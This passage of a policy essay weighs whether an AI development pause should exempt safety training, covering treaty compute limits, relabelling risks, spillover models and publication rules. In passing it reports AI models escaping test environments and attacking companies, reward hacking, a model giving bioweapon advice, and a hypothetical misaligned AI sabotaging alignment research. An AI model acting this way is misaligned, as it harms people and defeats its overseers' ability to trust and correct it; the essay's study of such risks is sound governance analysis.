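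The developer can also withdraw the model, or go back to an earlier version if the fault is recent. Withdrawal is certain to stop the harm if the model runs only on the developer's own computers. But the developer then loses revenue and its customers lose whatever they have built on the model, so both will press the authority to leave it in service. The authority could probably resist them for a fault as serious as the pathogen fault. For a moderate fault, such as a habit of overstating test results, a ban on retraining would probably mean that everyone keeps using the faulty model until the pause ends. If the developer has published the parameters, neither withdrawal nor retraining helps much, because people will still have their old copies.

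Repairs can also cause new problems. Belrose argued that too much training against jailbreaks may teach a model to treat its users as adversaries. Her example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a user that its rules were more important than not harming them. An authority that allowed repairs could reasonably require the developer to repeat its safety tests afterwards, since those tests run the model without training it.

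The need for repairs justifies small training runs that correct a documented fault in a model already in service. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not require approval for a run as small as the one in the pathogen case. A developer would need a different justification to run a large honesty programme or try a new alignment method on its best model.

### Learning by training

That justification comes from the way researchers learn about alignment. Belrose described the process as a feedback loop. Researchers evaluate how a model behaves, choose a correction, apply it and look again, since nobody gets a complex system right on the first try. They usually apply the correction by training. If L is a measure of how badly the model behaves and θ stands for its parameters, the training software calculates the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which small changes to the parameters increase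 L fastest. It then moves the parameters a small step η the opposite way:

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Belrose called neural networks "white boxes" because developers can read and change every parameter. Parents and animal trainers can't adjust individual connections in a brain and have to rely on example, reward and punishment, yet most children grow up reasonably decent. She took this as a reason for optimism about AI, where the tools are much more precise. Under a ban on safety training, researchers could examine a model but not use those tools to correct it.

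Researchers can observe that a model misbehaves, but they can seldom tell why from observation alone. To learn whether rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty makes it more honest or only makes it hedge, they can train two copies of the same model, one with the reward and one without. They can then ask both copies questions that the original model reliably answers correctly. If the rewarded copy now says it is unsure about those too, it has learned to hedge. Researchers can't make this comparison without training. Anthropic's experiment with environments that reward cheating relied on the same kind of comparison.

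Several people who replied to Belrose thought "white box" was the wrong term. One compared a trained model to a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, and objected that a box with many knobs on the outside is still a black box. On this view, training lets developers change any behaviour they can measure but doesn't show them what else has changed, so a model that behaves well in tests might not behave well elsewhere. Belrose answered that this is a question of how training generalises to new situations, which researchers can investigate by experiment. If she is right, that is a reason to permit the experiments, but not yet a reason to trust a model that has passed them.

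Researchers can also learn a great deal from existing models without making them more capable. One of Belrose's critics thought that GPT-4 alone could supply material for hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of work. Belrose believed in 2023 that GPT-4 was already quite well aligned, so researchers had little left to learn from it. That would be hard to believe of the models of 2026, which have broken out of test environments and attacked real companies, so a pause that began now would leave researchers with plenty of real misbehaviour to study.

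Much of this study would be inference, which needs no exemption. Researchers do have to train a model to test a remedy, but they can often use a small or old one, which doesn't advance the frontier. A remedy that works on a weak model may still fail on a strong one, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that this is often hard to tell in advance. The case for allowing alignment experiments is fairly strong for models well below the frontier and weaker for the most capable models, where experiments could reveal more but any accidental gain in capability would also matter more.

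### Belrose's case against the pause itself

Belrose opposed a pause altogether, rather than asking for an exemption, in an essay for the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten later summarised. She thought a worldwide pause was very unlikely, and that the global authority needed to enforce one could turn into a permanent tyranny. She expected chips to keep improving during a pause, causing capabilities to jump when it ended. An exemption for safety training would address none of these objections. But she also argued that a pause would damage alignment research, which bears directly on whether an exemption can work.

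Belrose thought alignment research had been going well, and gave several examples. Preference training had turned hard-to-control language models into helpful and harmless assistants. Constitutional AI and critiques written by models looked promising for supervising stronger systems. Researchers had also just shown that they could train a model entirely on text from an already aligned model, which kept objectionable material out of the training data. She expected some readers to object that these methods also make models more capable. She agreed, and concluded that alignment and capabilities are "almost inseparable", so it might be impossible for alignment research to flourish without progress in capability research.

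Belrose also argued from history. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. Belrose thought this work had achieved very little and had spread some misleading ideas. She noted that MIRI, a leader in the theoretical work, had admitted failure. She also noted that many researchers now considered Stuart Russell's work on "assistance games", a theory of how machines could learn what people want, mostly irrelevant to modern AI. She expected a pause to cause another "winter", in which plausible but false speculation would become orthodoxy because nobody had the evidence to refute it.

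Belrose agrees with supporters of an exemption that alignment research needs training, but if alignment and capability work really are almost inseparable, an exemption is very hard to write. To keep alignment research healthy, it would have to allow preference training and training on model-written text. These methods also make products better, so the pause would stop much less than it appeared to. An exemption narrow enough to hold capability still would rule out the methods that Belrose credits with most of the progress in alignment. In her view, approving projects one by one would not solve the problem. She predicted that governments would review safety research for its effects on capability, and that this would slow the research substantially, much as drug regulation slows medical research.

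Belrose's historical argument is the easiest part of her case to answer. Researchers before 2020 had no capable models, but researchers in a pause would keep the ones they had. When critics raised this, she said that she didn't literally expect a return to pure theory, only research of much lower quality. The early period also produced more than she suggested. A researcher whose reviews she had cited against assistance games replied that much of the early work on learning from human feedback, the method at the top of her list of successes, came from Russell's own centre at Berkeley. Still, some experienced researchers shared her low opinion of the period. One who had studied the inner workings of DeepMind's AlphaZero would have given up ten years of pre-2018 alignment research for one year of current progress.

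Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that alignment research depends on frontier models, and still conclude that slower development is safer. Suppose AI passes through a series of capability levels. Call the time that developers spend at level k T_k, and the rate of safety progress at that level s_k. By the time they reach level n, total safety progress is

s_1T_1 + s_2T_2 + … + s_(n−1)T_(n−1)

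If Belrose is right, safety research speeds up as models improve, because better models are better to study and can help with the research. But if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long at each capability level, so they make half as much safety progress by the time models reach any given level. A slower pace may well mean less safety progress per calendar year, but it still means more before each new level arrives, which matters more if the danger grows with capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of evaluating risks, and that there is little point in finding out that a model is unsafe if nobody can stop its development or release.

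In the same sum, a pause extends T_k at the current level, and its benefit is the extra time multiplied by s_k, the rate of safety progress. A ban on safety training lowers s_k. If s_k fell to a tenth of its usual value, a five-year pause would yield as much safety progress as six months at the normal rate. Even with a full exemption, s_k would probably fall over time as researchers used up the easier discoveries, which is one reason Carlsmith expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable.

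Belrose's claim that the two kinds of work are almost inseparable is harder to answer, but even if it is true, they may advance at different rates. In the model of the safety range and the frontier, a training run can raise both, and it helps if it raises the safety range more. Training a model to refuse the disguised pathogen request might add a good deal to safety and almost nothing to capability, while training it to follow complicated instructions might do the opposite, even if the developer sincerely describes both as alignment. An authority could tell these runs apart without a clean line between safety and capability, provided it could estimate how much each would add to either, but an exemption based only on the developer's stated aim would treat them alike.

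## The case against a safety exemption

Opponents of an exemption doubt that an authority could reliably estimate how much each training run would add to safety and to capability. The developer knows far more about its run than the authority, and it gains if the authority guesses wrong. Even honest safety work may make models slightly more capable, and over a long pause these gains could add up. A ban that applies regardless of purpose is easier to check, though it stops some work that almost everyone would like to continue.

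### Relabelling

Suppose a pause bans training that makes models better programmers but exempts training that makes them honest. A developer with thousands of idle chips proposes to teach its coding assistant to report failed tests accurately. The assistant attempts many programming problems, a program runs the tests, and training rewards reports that match the results. The developer also rewards passing the tests, because otherwise the assistant might learn to give up early and truthfully report that its program doesn't work. The run is then nearly the same as the reinforcement learning that produces better programmers, even though the developer has not lied to the authority enforcing the pause.

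*Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (2026) describes this problem for a different exemption, one that would let developers train models for biology and other sciences. Developers could argue that practice at machine learning research should be permitted because it might transfer to biology, and could "accidentally" end up with an AI that can improve itself. The essay still favours specialised training. It estimates that devoting a frontier model's entire compute and data budget to biology would make it 10 to 100 times better at biology, because skill in one field transfers only weakly to others. If transfer is that weak, narrow safety training shouldn't add much to general ability either, but honesty training for a general assistant is not narrow, since users want the assistant to be honest about everything it does.

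Developers have more reason to relabel other training as safety work once a pause begins, because exempt work is then the main use for their training staff. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet any condition a treaty sets for relaxing its limits, whether or not doing so serves the condition's intent. They would presumably work as hard to qualify for an exemption. Finke adds that the easiest conditions to verify tend to measure risk less accurately. A compute limit has this weakness, since a small run can be dangerous and a large one harmless. A test of a run's purpose is meant to track risk more closely, but most of the evidence about purpose comes from the developer.

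Treaties often set numerical limits to avoid disputes over definitions. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. That same year, India detonated a nuclear device and described the explosion as peaceful. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for peaceful nuclear explosions in 1976, they applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each explosion.

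No number works as well for AI, but compute comes closest. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to defining compute thresholds, but they think defining and prohibiting dangerous research into algorithms would take significant effort.

Relabelling is a serious problem for an exemption that relies on the developer's declared aim. It is less of a problem for an exemption limited to, for example, fine-tuning on written refusals, because an inspector could read the examples and check what the model is being trained to do.

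### Small gains that add up

An exemption could also weaken a pause even if no one abused it. When researchers find a better way to train models to be honest, other developers may be able to use the same method to train for other things. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. They also note that a single discovery can bring a much larger gain. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress.

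Suppose that exempt safety research keeps algorithms improving at a fraction f of the usual rate. If a given capability takes C_0 operations at the start of the pause, then after t years it takes

C_t = C_0 / 3^(ft)

If f is a quarter, the compute needed falls by about a quarter in the first year, which could be tolerable in a short pause. After 10 years it has fallen by a factor of 16, and after 20 years by a factor of 243. A model that took 10^24 FLOP at the start, the most the draft treaty allows, would then take about 4 × 10^21, which is below the level at which the treaty requires approval. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so they have more reason to worry about these gains than someone who wants a six-month pause.

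Nobody knows how much safety research advances capabilities compared with capability research. In modelling a compute budget, the AI Futures Project assumed that safety research on 25% of a company's compute would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capability research. That would make safety research a fifth as effective at raising capability per unit of compute.

Better algorithms would also make the ban harder to enforce. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by two-thirds each year, inspectors have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips to keep the same assurance. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

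This argument applies mainly to research into new methods. When a developer uses a standard method to stop one model from explaining how to grow a pathogen, other developers learn almost nothing about training more capable models.

### A ban that ignores purpose

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the fullest attempt to write such a ban. It would begin as an agreement between the United States and China, and other countries would join later. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

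Scher and colleagues count any computation that optimises a model's parameters as a training run, so their limits apply equally to training a model to refuse harmful requests and training it to hack better. Purpose becomes relevant only when a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation. Their draft then treats the work as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the developer could not defend itself by saying it meant to make its model more honest.

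Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use compute as a proxy. Their limit of 10^24 FLOP for new models is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that the limits must allow for algorithms improving before an agreement takes effect.

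The lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training targets models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. A treaty cannot recall the published copies, but it can stop developers from making large changes to them.

The American and Chinese inspectors who approve runs above 10^22 FLOP must be present at the training site, and either side may refuse a run or demand changes. The treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. It also approves in advance the small changes that the developer may make during the run.

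These conditions would be awkward for safety training because it often involves trial and error. If a developer found halfway through a run that its model was adding pointless caveats to exploit an honesty reward, as Anthropic did in February, it would want to change the scoring immediately. Unless the technical body had foreseen that change, the developer would presumably have to stop and apply again.

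The list of approved techniques for runs of this size covers training algorithms, model designs and ways of generating data. Scher and colleagues would treat a new technique in such a run as evidence that someone had done forbidden research. A developer with a promising new method of honesty training would therefore have to get it onto the list first, and could gather evidence for it only from small runs.

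Small runs are subject to the draft's research restrictions too. Article VIII restricts new training methods for general-purpose AI if they would significantly raise capability towards superintelligence or greatly reduce the compute needed. The technical body decides which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Countries must not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The article explicitly permits work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, that doesn't advance general abilities. It doesn't mention alignment research, so a method that made models both more honest and much better at reasoning could fall under the restrictions.

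Article IV allows exceptions for "safety evaluations" and other activities that the technical body's director judges safe. The technical body can presume approval for such activities between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China can each veto an exception.

Work meant to improve safety is not always safe in this sense. Anthropic's experiment with environments that reward cheating had a safety purpose, but it produced a model that gave advice on biological weapons. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the exceptions somewhat more broadly, as covering specialised training "for narrow safety or medical purposes". On that reading, a developer could ask permission for a particular safety run above the limits, but alignment training as a whole would still not be exempt.

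### What developers could still train

Much safety training is small enough that it wouldn't need one. Consider a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which uses about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. (Models of this kind activate only some of their parameters at a time, and only the active ones count towards the compute.) Suppose the developer fine-tunes it on a billion tokens, or a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each. At six operations per active parameter per token, this takes

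6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^9 ≈ 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about a forty-fifth of the draft's approval threshold. A developer could use a million conversations to teach a model a great deal about refusing dangerous requests without having to tell anyone.

Reinforcement learning costs more, because generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, on top of the six for training on it. Suppose the developer uses 100,000 prompts, and the model writes 16 answers of 2,000 tokens to each. That makes 3.2 billion tokens and about 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, still less than a tenth of the approval level. But if the answers are records of an agent working through long tasks, they might average 20,000 tokens each. The run then takes 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and a slightly larger one would need approval. (This leaves out the cost of running an AI judge.)

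The draft doesn't specify whether generating answers counts as training compute, but its definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning as a whole process, which suggests that it should. If only parameter updates counted, the longer run would take about 7.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Small capability runs are legal under the same limits. The developer could spend the same 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP on a billion tokens of difficult programming problems with worked solutions, and it wouldn't have to report that run either. The limits apply to each run separately, and the draft's articles on definitions and training have no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so a developer could do dozens of small runs that together exceed 10^22 FLOP. The technical body could respond by lowering the threshold, and in an emergency its director can do this immediately for up to 30 days.

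Finke points out that a compute limit alone will not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms will keep improving models below the limit. This is why the draft also restricts research. A compute limit is easy to check, but it allows some capability work along with small safety runs. Research restrictions block some of that capability work, but they require judgements about what a method is likely to do, much as an exemption would.

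### Models that do alignment research

Some people want to use a pause to train AI systems to do alignment research themselves, which is much more ambitious than making repairs. If that worked, a short pause might be enough. OpenAI once had a team devoted to this goal, since disbanded, and Scher and colleagues describe the goal as a key focus for Anthropic's alignment researchers. They concede that the approach might work if developers were much more cautious than they are today, but they call it "an irresponsible gamble" for two main reasons.

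One argument against an exemption is that aligning a superintelligence looks very difficult, so the first AI systems with roughly human-level abilities may not be able to solve the problem quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them increases the risk they are meant to remove.

The other is that people would have to rely on the systems doing the research. This would work only if the systems were already aligned and trying to help, or if they were misaligned but their developers could still get useful work out of them through restrictions and monitoring. Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely on the face of it, and that it would be hard to justify confidence in either. A misaligned system might, for example, propose a training method that makes its successors look honest without making them so, and researchers who needed its help to understand the problem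 might not notice.

An exemption for training models to do alignment research would also be unusually easy to exploit. A model that does alignment research has to design experiments, write training code and interpret the results, and it needs the same skills to make the next model more capable. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before AI systems can automate AI research, but this exemption would let developers train that ability.

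*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports considerable effort to hold capabilities back, but rejects the view that people working on AI safety should largely give up on technical progress. It argues that learning to make AI systems safe, especially systems that do alignment research, is extremely worthwhile even if alignment is difficult.

The evidence from 2026 supports both sides. In the Anthropic project that Fist and colleagues cite, models made much more progress than two human researchers on an open safety problem, so they could help substantially with safety research. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of test environments and attacked real companies, which makes it harder to trust them with research that nobody can fully check. For now, these incidents are a stronger argument against training models to do alignment research than against letting human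 researchers use existing models. The draft allows this use, but its research restrictions still apply to the work.

### Allowing only inference

The AI Futures Project's inference-only rule is a simpler ban that would let companies use their compute only to serve outside customers. Auditors wouldn't have to decide whether a training run was for safety, because the rule would allow no training runs. They would only have to confirm that the work a company described as serving customers actually did so. The group thinks the government could introduce some form of pacing with little preparation.

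A company could still get around this rule by having a friendly customer use its models to generate training data, or to attempt and grade reinforcement learning tasks, and then taking back the results. It could also store up data to use when the ban ended. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, and would rely on auditors, whistleblowers and heavy penalties to enforce this. Engineers could also keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. The relabelling problem is smaller under this rule than under a safety exemption, but it remains.

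Hardware can help enforce an inference-only rule. Scher and colleagues explain that, with 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does. Inspectors could connect the chips with slow cables, so that a data centre could still serve customers but couldn't train large models. But slow cables can't block training that improves a model's programming while allowing training that makes it more honest, since both use the chips in much the same way.

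The AI Futures Project doesn't oppose safety training in principle, and it regards the inference-only rule as a stopgap until the government can introduce measures that allow training to resume. Its proposal supports refusing an exemption at the start of a pause, when nobody has yet worked out how to check compliance with one, but gives little support for refusing one for several years.

### What a refusal would cost

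One drawback of refusing an exemption is that developers could not retrain faulty models in service. This matters little under the draft treaty, because most such repairs would take less than 10^22 FLOP. Under an inference-only rule, a developer couldn't retrain its model at all and would have to rely on filters or withdraw it. That may be acceptable for a few weeks, but it becomes harder to defend as users find new jailbreaks.

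The loss of research could be more serious. Belrose's essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, lists this first among three ways a pause would make catastrophe more likely, because researchers could test their ideas only on models like GPT-4 or weaker ones. Under the draft treaty, researchers would keep whatever models existed when it took effect. With a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, they could fine-tune on up to about 45 billion tokens without approval, and on ten times as many with it. They would mainly lose the chance to try new methods at large scale or on models more capable than today's, and those experiments are also the most likely to raise capability.

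A commenter on the LessWrong post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* answers that hardly anyone has seriously tried theoretical alignment research, so nobody knows that progress requires more advanced AI. If it does, the commenter argues, governments can lift the pause and raise capabilities slowly. This is a fair reply to people who are certain that theory can't work, but it assumes that restarting would be easy. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would both have to agree to lasting changes in the limits.

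The draft's conditions for ending the halt add to the difficulty. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until there is a strong field of alignment research that has been solving alignment problems for years. Researchers who can't test their best methods on the most capable models will take longer to build that record, and critics could object that their successes came only on weaker models. The technical body could authorise larger experiments when researchers show that they need them, but researchers would have to show this without the results they hoped to get from those experiments.

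The technical body would also have considerable power over what counts as safe. It would maintain the list of techniques, decide which research is forbidden and grant exceptions. Without a safety exemption, it would not have to judge the purpose of every run, but it would still have to judge whole categories of methods.

Finke argues that governments may be less willing to join a treaty if a council of experts decides when its limits may be relaxed, and the same problem applies to a safety exemption. Governments may be more or less cautious than the experts, or may weigh the dangers differently, for example by caring more about unemployment and less about AI systems that escape control. They would then see the council's decisions as a limit on their sovereignty.

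The draft treaty lets either the United States or China overrule the technical body, which protects their sovereignty but exposes safety work to their rivalry. Either government could block a large alignment run in the other country because it suspected a hidden capability project. A developer would also have to show all its training code and data to the technical body, which would share information about the run with both governments. Some developers might give up a useful safety run rather than accept that.

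Scher and colleagues accept drawbacks like these because they think wrongly approving a safety run is worse than wrongly refusing one. If the technical body wrongly refuses a run, it can approve the run later, although people may have to live with a worse model in the meantime. If it wrongly approves a run that reveals a much cheaper way to train powerful models, it can't make other developers forget the method.

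## The case for allowing safety work under a budget and publication rules

A regulator could worry less about approving the wrong run if companies gained little by passing off capability research as safety work. The AI Futures Project tried to achieve this in a plan it published in August 2026. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research and publish the results, and auditors would mainly check that they had published. The group drafted its ideas in about a week, in response to the July letter from employees of AI companies, and calls them tentative. It designed them to slow AI development, so they would need changes to work under a full halt.

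### How the shares and the publication rule work

The US government would require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers, which would keep revenue coming in, and eventually at least 25% for safety research. That would leave up to 5% for capability research. The group offers these figures as examples. A company could also donate its safety compute to nonprofits that study AI safety.

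The safety minimum would start much lower, at about 5%, so that the government could accept the outcome even if companies used all of it for capabilities. By default, a company would publish the results of everything it ran on this compute, along with all the code except a few parts agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. A safety researcher who wanted to withhold more could appeal to outside auditors, who would have the full records of the work and be instructed to make sure that any capability progress was published. The government would adjust these rules until the compute was producing safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raise the minimum to 25%. It would also measure the capabilities of each company's models, including unreleased ones, and change the shares if capabilities were advancing too fast.

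A developer might train its coding assistant to report failed tests and also reward it for passing them. Under a safety exemption, an inspector would have to decide whether this was safety training. The publication rule would let the developer go ahead within its safety compute budget, but require it to publish the training code and whatever it had learned about making the model a better programmer.

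The 5% starting level is close to the share of compute that at least one company already uses for safety work. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Safety work's share of Anthropic's total compute was lower, because the company also uses compute to serve customers. A 5% minimum would therefore change what Anthropic publishes more than how much safety research it does, while a 25% minimum would require at least four times as much safety compute.

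It isn't obvious that companies could use that much compute well. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute doesn't measure the whole effort, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The AI Futures Project replies in effect that some safety research and high-quality monitoring of models in use do need a lot of compute. It recommends that the government and companies start with a trial at 5–20%, partly to work out the details of the publication rule.

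### What companies would gain by cheating

If a company used some of its safety chips to find a training method that halved the cost of training an AI to program well, it could gain a lead over its rivals by keeping the method secret. Under the publication rule, the company would pay for the experiment and its rivals would get the method free. The AI Futures Project expects this to remove the incentive to use safety chips for capability research. Readers of the published work could also spot flagrant violations, which the group thinks a regulator would struggle to catch by judging each project's purpose.

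This would be a big change from current practice. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* observed that frontier labs rarely share research that makes frontier models more capable and publish little of their safety work on those models either. Publishing more of the safety work would have benefits of its own. Amodei argues that other companies can adopt published safety innovations, and he counts this among the ways Anthropic hopes to make the whole industry safer.

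A 25% minimum weakens this incentive, though. A company that is free to choose its experiments weighs the compute each one needs against the gain, and publication shrinks the gain. Under the minimum, the company has to use the compute anyway, so the amount an experiment needs is no longer a reason to avoid it. The company can pick whichever publishable project helps it most, and that may be one that makes its models better. The main deterrent is that publishing would also help rivals. A company in the lead has good reason to avoid that, but a company in fourth place has less to lose, and any company might choose improvements that suit its own models and chips better than anyone else's.

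The rule also does not stop a company from using a published gain in its own products. The proposal sets no deadline for publication, so the company might have a head start of several months. Even if every company published immediately, they would all improve together, and the frontier would advance faster than the government intended. The capability measurements are meant to detect this, but they would do so only after the improvements had happened.

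A minimum also doesn't ensure that the research is good. Auditors who check only for publication could not object if a company filled its quota with huge, uninformative experiments. Still, a minimum has two advantages over the scheme the group likes best in theory, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The group worries that a risk cap would reward companies for keeping near-term risk low and give them too little reason to do long-term alignment research. A compute rule is also harder for a government to abuse, because it applies the same percentages to every company.

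### How much spillover would undo

Honest safety research may also make models more capable. To estimate the effect of its plan, the AI Futures Project imagined that the government introduced the 70%, 25% and 5% shares once AI could fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. If c is the share of compute for capability research, s the share for safety research, and χ the spillover from each unit of safety compute, which the group's assumptions put at a fifth, then the effective capability share is

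c + χs = 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 10%

Safety research would therefore double the effective amount of capability research. The group points out that a rule requiring a company to use 90% of its compute for customers would have the same effect on capabilities if the company spent the remaining 10% on capability research. The group cites no measurement to support its assumed value of 0.2.

A model by the economist Li Gan gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, took many of his starting values from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, his hypothetical company puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. It takes 18 months to get from Automated Coder to an AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Its compute doubles every six months, and research speed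 rises with the square root of the compute spent on research, so a quarter of the compute gives half the speed. With the AI Futures Project's shares, Gan's equations give a total time in months of

T = 12 log₂(1 + 1.83/m), where m = √[(0.05 + 0.25χ) / (0.5 + 0.05χ)]

Here m is the speed of research compared with full speed, for the same level of capability and the same date.

| Spillover χ | Effective capability share | Months to the endpoint | Delay in months |
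|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 33 | 15 |
| 0.2 (the assumed value) | 10% | 28 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 15% | 26 | 8 |
| 1 | 30% | 22 | 4 |

At the assumed value, spillover cancels about a third of the delay that the plan would otherwise cause. If safety research helped capabilities as much as capability research does, it would cancel about three-quarters. The exact numbers are unreliable, because the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model differs from Gan's and the square-root rule makes small amounts of research compute very productive. But the estimate supports starting with a low minimum. At 5%, safety research could add at most five percentage points to the effective capability share, even if all of it were really capability research.

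### Private audits and limits on AI researchers

The AI Futures Project regards a version without publication as a serious alternative. A company would keep its safety research private. Auditors would verify that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The government would set the safety minimum based on the size of those gains.

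In the coding assistant's case, auditors would accept that teaching a model to report failures is safety research, then measure how much better the model had become at programming. If the company could use the same method to improve its next model, the auditors would count that as a gain. They could tolerate misjudging a single run, because the minimum would depend on the gains from the whole safety programme. But they would have to judge the purpose of each project, which the publication rule was meant to avoid, and a company that valued its private gains would have a strong reason to understate them.

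The same difficulty comes up in another of the group's proposals, under which companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier to carry out or assist with AI research and development. It would take longer for the models doing this work to become capable enough to sabotage it or to train their successors to share their aims, but safety researchers could not use the best models as assistants. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. It also mentions banning safety research outside the published share, so that auditors could tell safety research from capability research by which compute it used. Amodei's proposed waiting period would need some way to tell the two apart too.

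### Who should give up the compute, and when

Giving safety work more compute leaves less for other uses. The AI Futures Project's plan would cut capability research to 5% of compute, compared with 50% in Gan's example of a company developing AI at full speed, and give the difference to safety and customers. Gan considers whether customers should give up some compute instead.

Compute taken from customers or from capability research can support the same amount of safety research, but the side effects differ. If the compute comes from customers, they get less service now and new capabilities arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, stronger models arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each level of capability but also exposes the world to the risks of each level for longer. Customers are also worse off in this case, because they wait longer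 for better models and for the compute that will become available when capability research is finished.

In Gan's main case, taking a unit of compute from capability research reduces the total risk by 25% more than taking it from customers. If customers could use all the compute that capability research will eventually release, the delay means that taking compute from research loses about 68% more services, so customers are the better source. If they could use none of it, taking compute from capability research loses slightly fewer services and still reduces risk more. The better source changes at the point where customers would end up with 63.5% of all compute.

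The best source of compute for extra safety work also depends on how much of its compute a company already spends on capability research. If that share is above 64%, taking a percentage point from research causes so little delay that the compute should always come from there. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

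Gan's advice on timing seems to conflict with the AI Futures Project's plan. He starts from that group's illustrative 75% chance that people lose control of AI if development proceeds at full speed. If customers can give up services worth about two months of normal use, keeping safety's share of compute at just under 15% throughout lowers the chance to 58%, while spending the same budget early lowers it to 51%. The best schedule begins with more than a third of all compute on safety and cuts this to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Early spending helps more because what researchers learn early helps against all the danger still ahead, and customers lose less at the start, when there is less compute and the models are weaker. If the chance at full speed is only 25%, early spending lowers it to 14%.

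The AI Futures Project would start the safety share at 5% and raise it to 25%. Its proposal differs from Gan's partly because Gan assumes a regulator can see exactly what a company uses its compute for, while the AI Futures Project expects enforcement to take practice. A trial that begins before AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone could satisfy both, since the larger share would be ready when the dangerous period starts.

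They may also disagree about when safety research is most productive. The AI Futures Project thinks time late in the process is much more valuable, because more capable AI systems can help with alignment. In Gan's model, shifting safety compute later relative to compute for customers could make sense only if the productivity of safety research more than tripled over the period. That could happen if AI systems became good alignment researchers and people could trust their work.

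In Gan's model, uncertainty about spillover worsens a regulator's results more than uncertainty about how well safety research works. Gan tested fixed rules on 13 sets of assumptions. Without spillover, and with the same loss to customers, a regulator who had to choose the shares in advance did at most 0.15 percentage points worse than one who knew the facts. With spillover, the gap reached 5.9 points. Spillover speeds up development, which leaves customers better off than planned, and an informed regulator would have used that slack for more safety research.

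Nobody has yet put such a minimum into force. In 2023, OpenAI voluntarily pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, provides for monitoring and independent auditors but, as Gan notes, sets no amount of compute for safety. Companies may also lack the records to show whether they comply with a minimum. Anthropic assesses its computing resources as a single pool and based its 6% estimate on best-effort labels for one week. It has begun to publish such figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and plans to have embedded evaluators monitor them.

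### What publication could cost

The AI Futures Project recognises that the more a company has to publish, the less it will want to use its best technology in published research. If companies had to release all their code and every intermediate result, they would probably keep their production code and algorithms out of safety experiments. Researchers would then study older or simplified models, and their results might not apply to the models people use. The group therefore wants exceptions and appeals, but companies could use each exception to hide capability research.

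Some safety work is dangerous to publish for other reasons. The refusal examples in the pathogen case include the kinds of request that got past the model's defences. The code and environments from Anthropic's experiment with rewarding cheating would help anyone who wanted to produce a similarly dangerous model. The group gives only one example of an agreed exception, for code that reveals a model's architecture, and that exception protects trade secrets. A workable rule would also need exceptions for hazardous material.

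Publication also helps competitors abroad, because a Chinese company could read the results without setting aside any compute for safety itself. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead in raw capability, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, because much of China's progress relies on American models and methods. If American companies published capability insights, the lead might shrink faster, though how much they would give away depends on whether Chinese companies would have stolen the same methods anyway. Because of this risk, the group's domestic plan limits publication to safety research, although the group has recommended making all AI research public under an international agreement.

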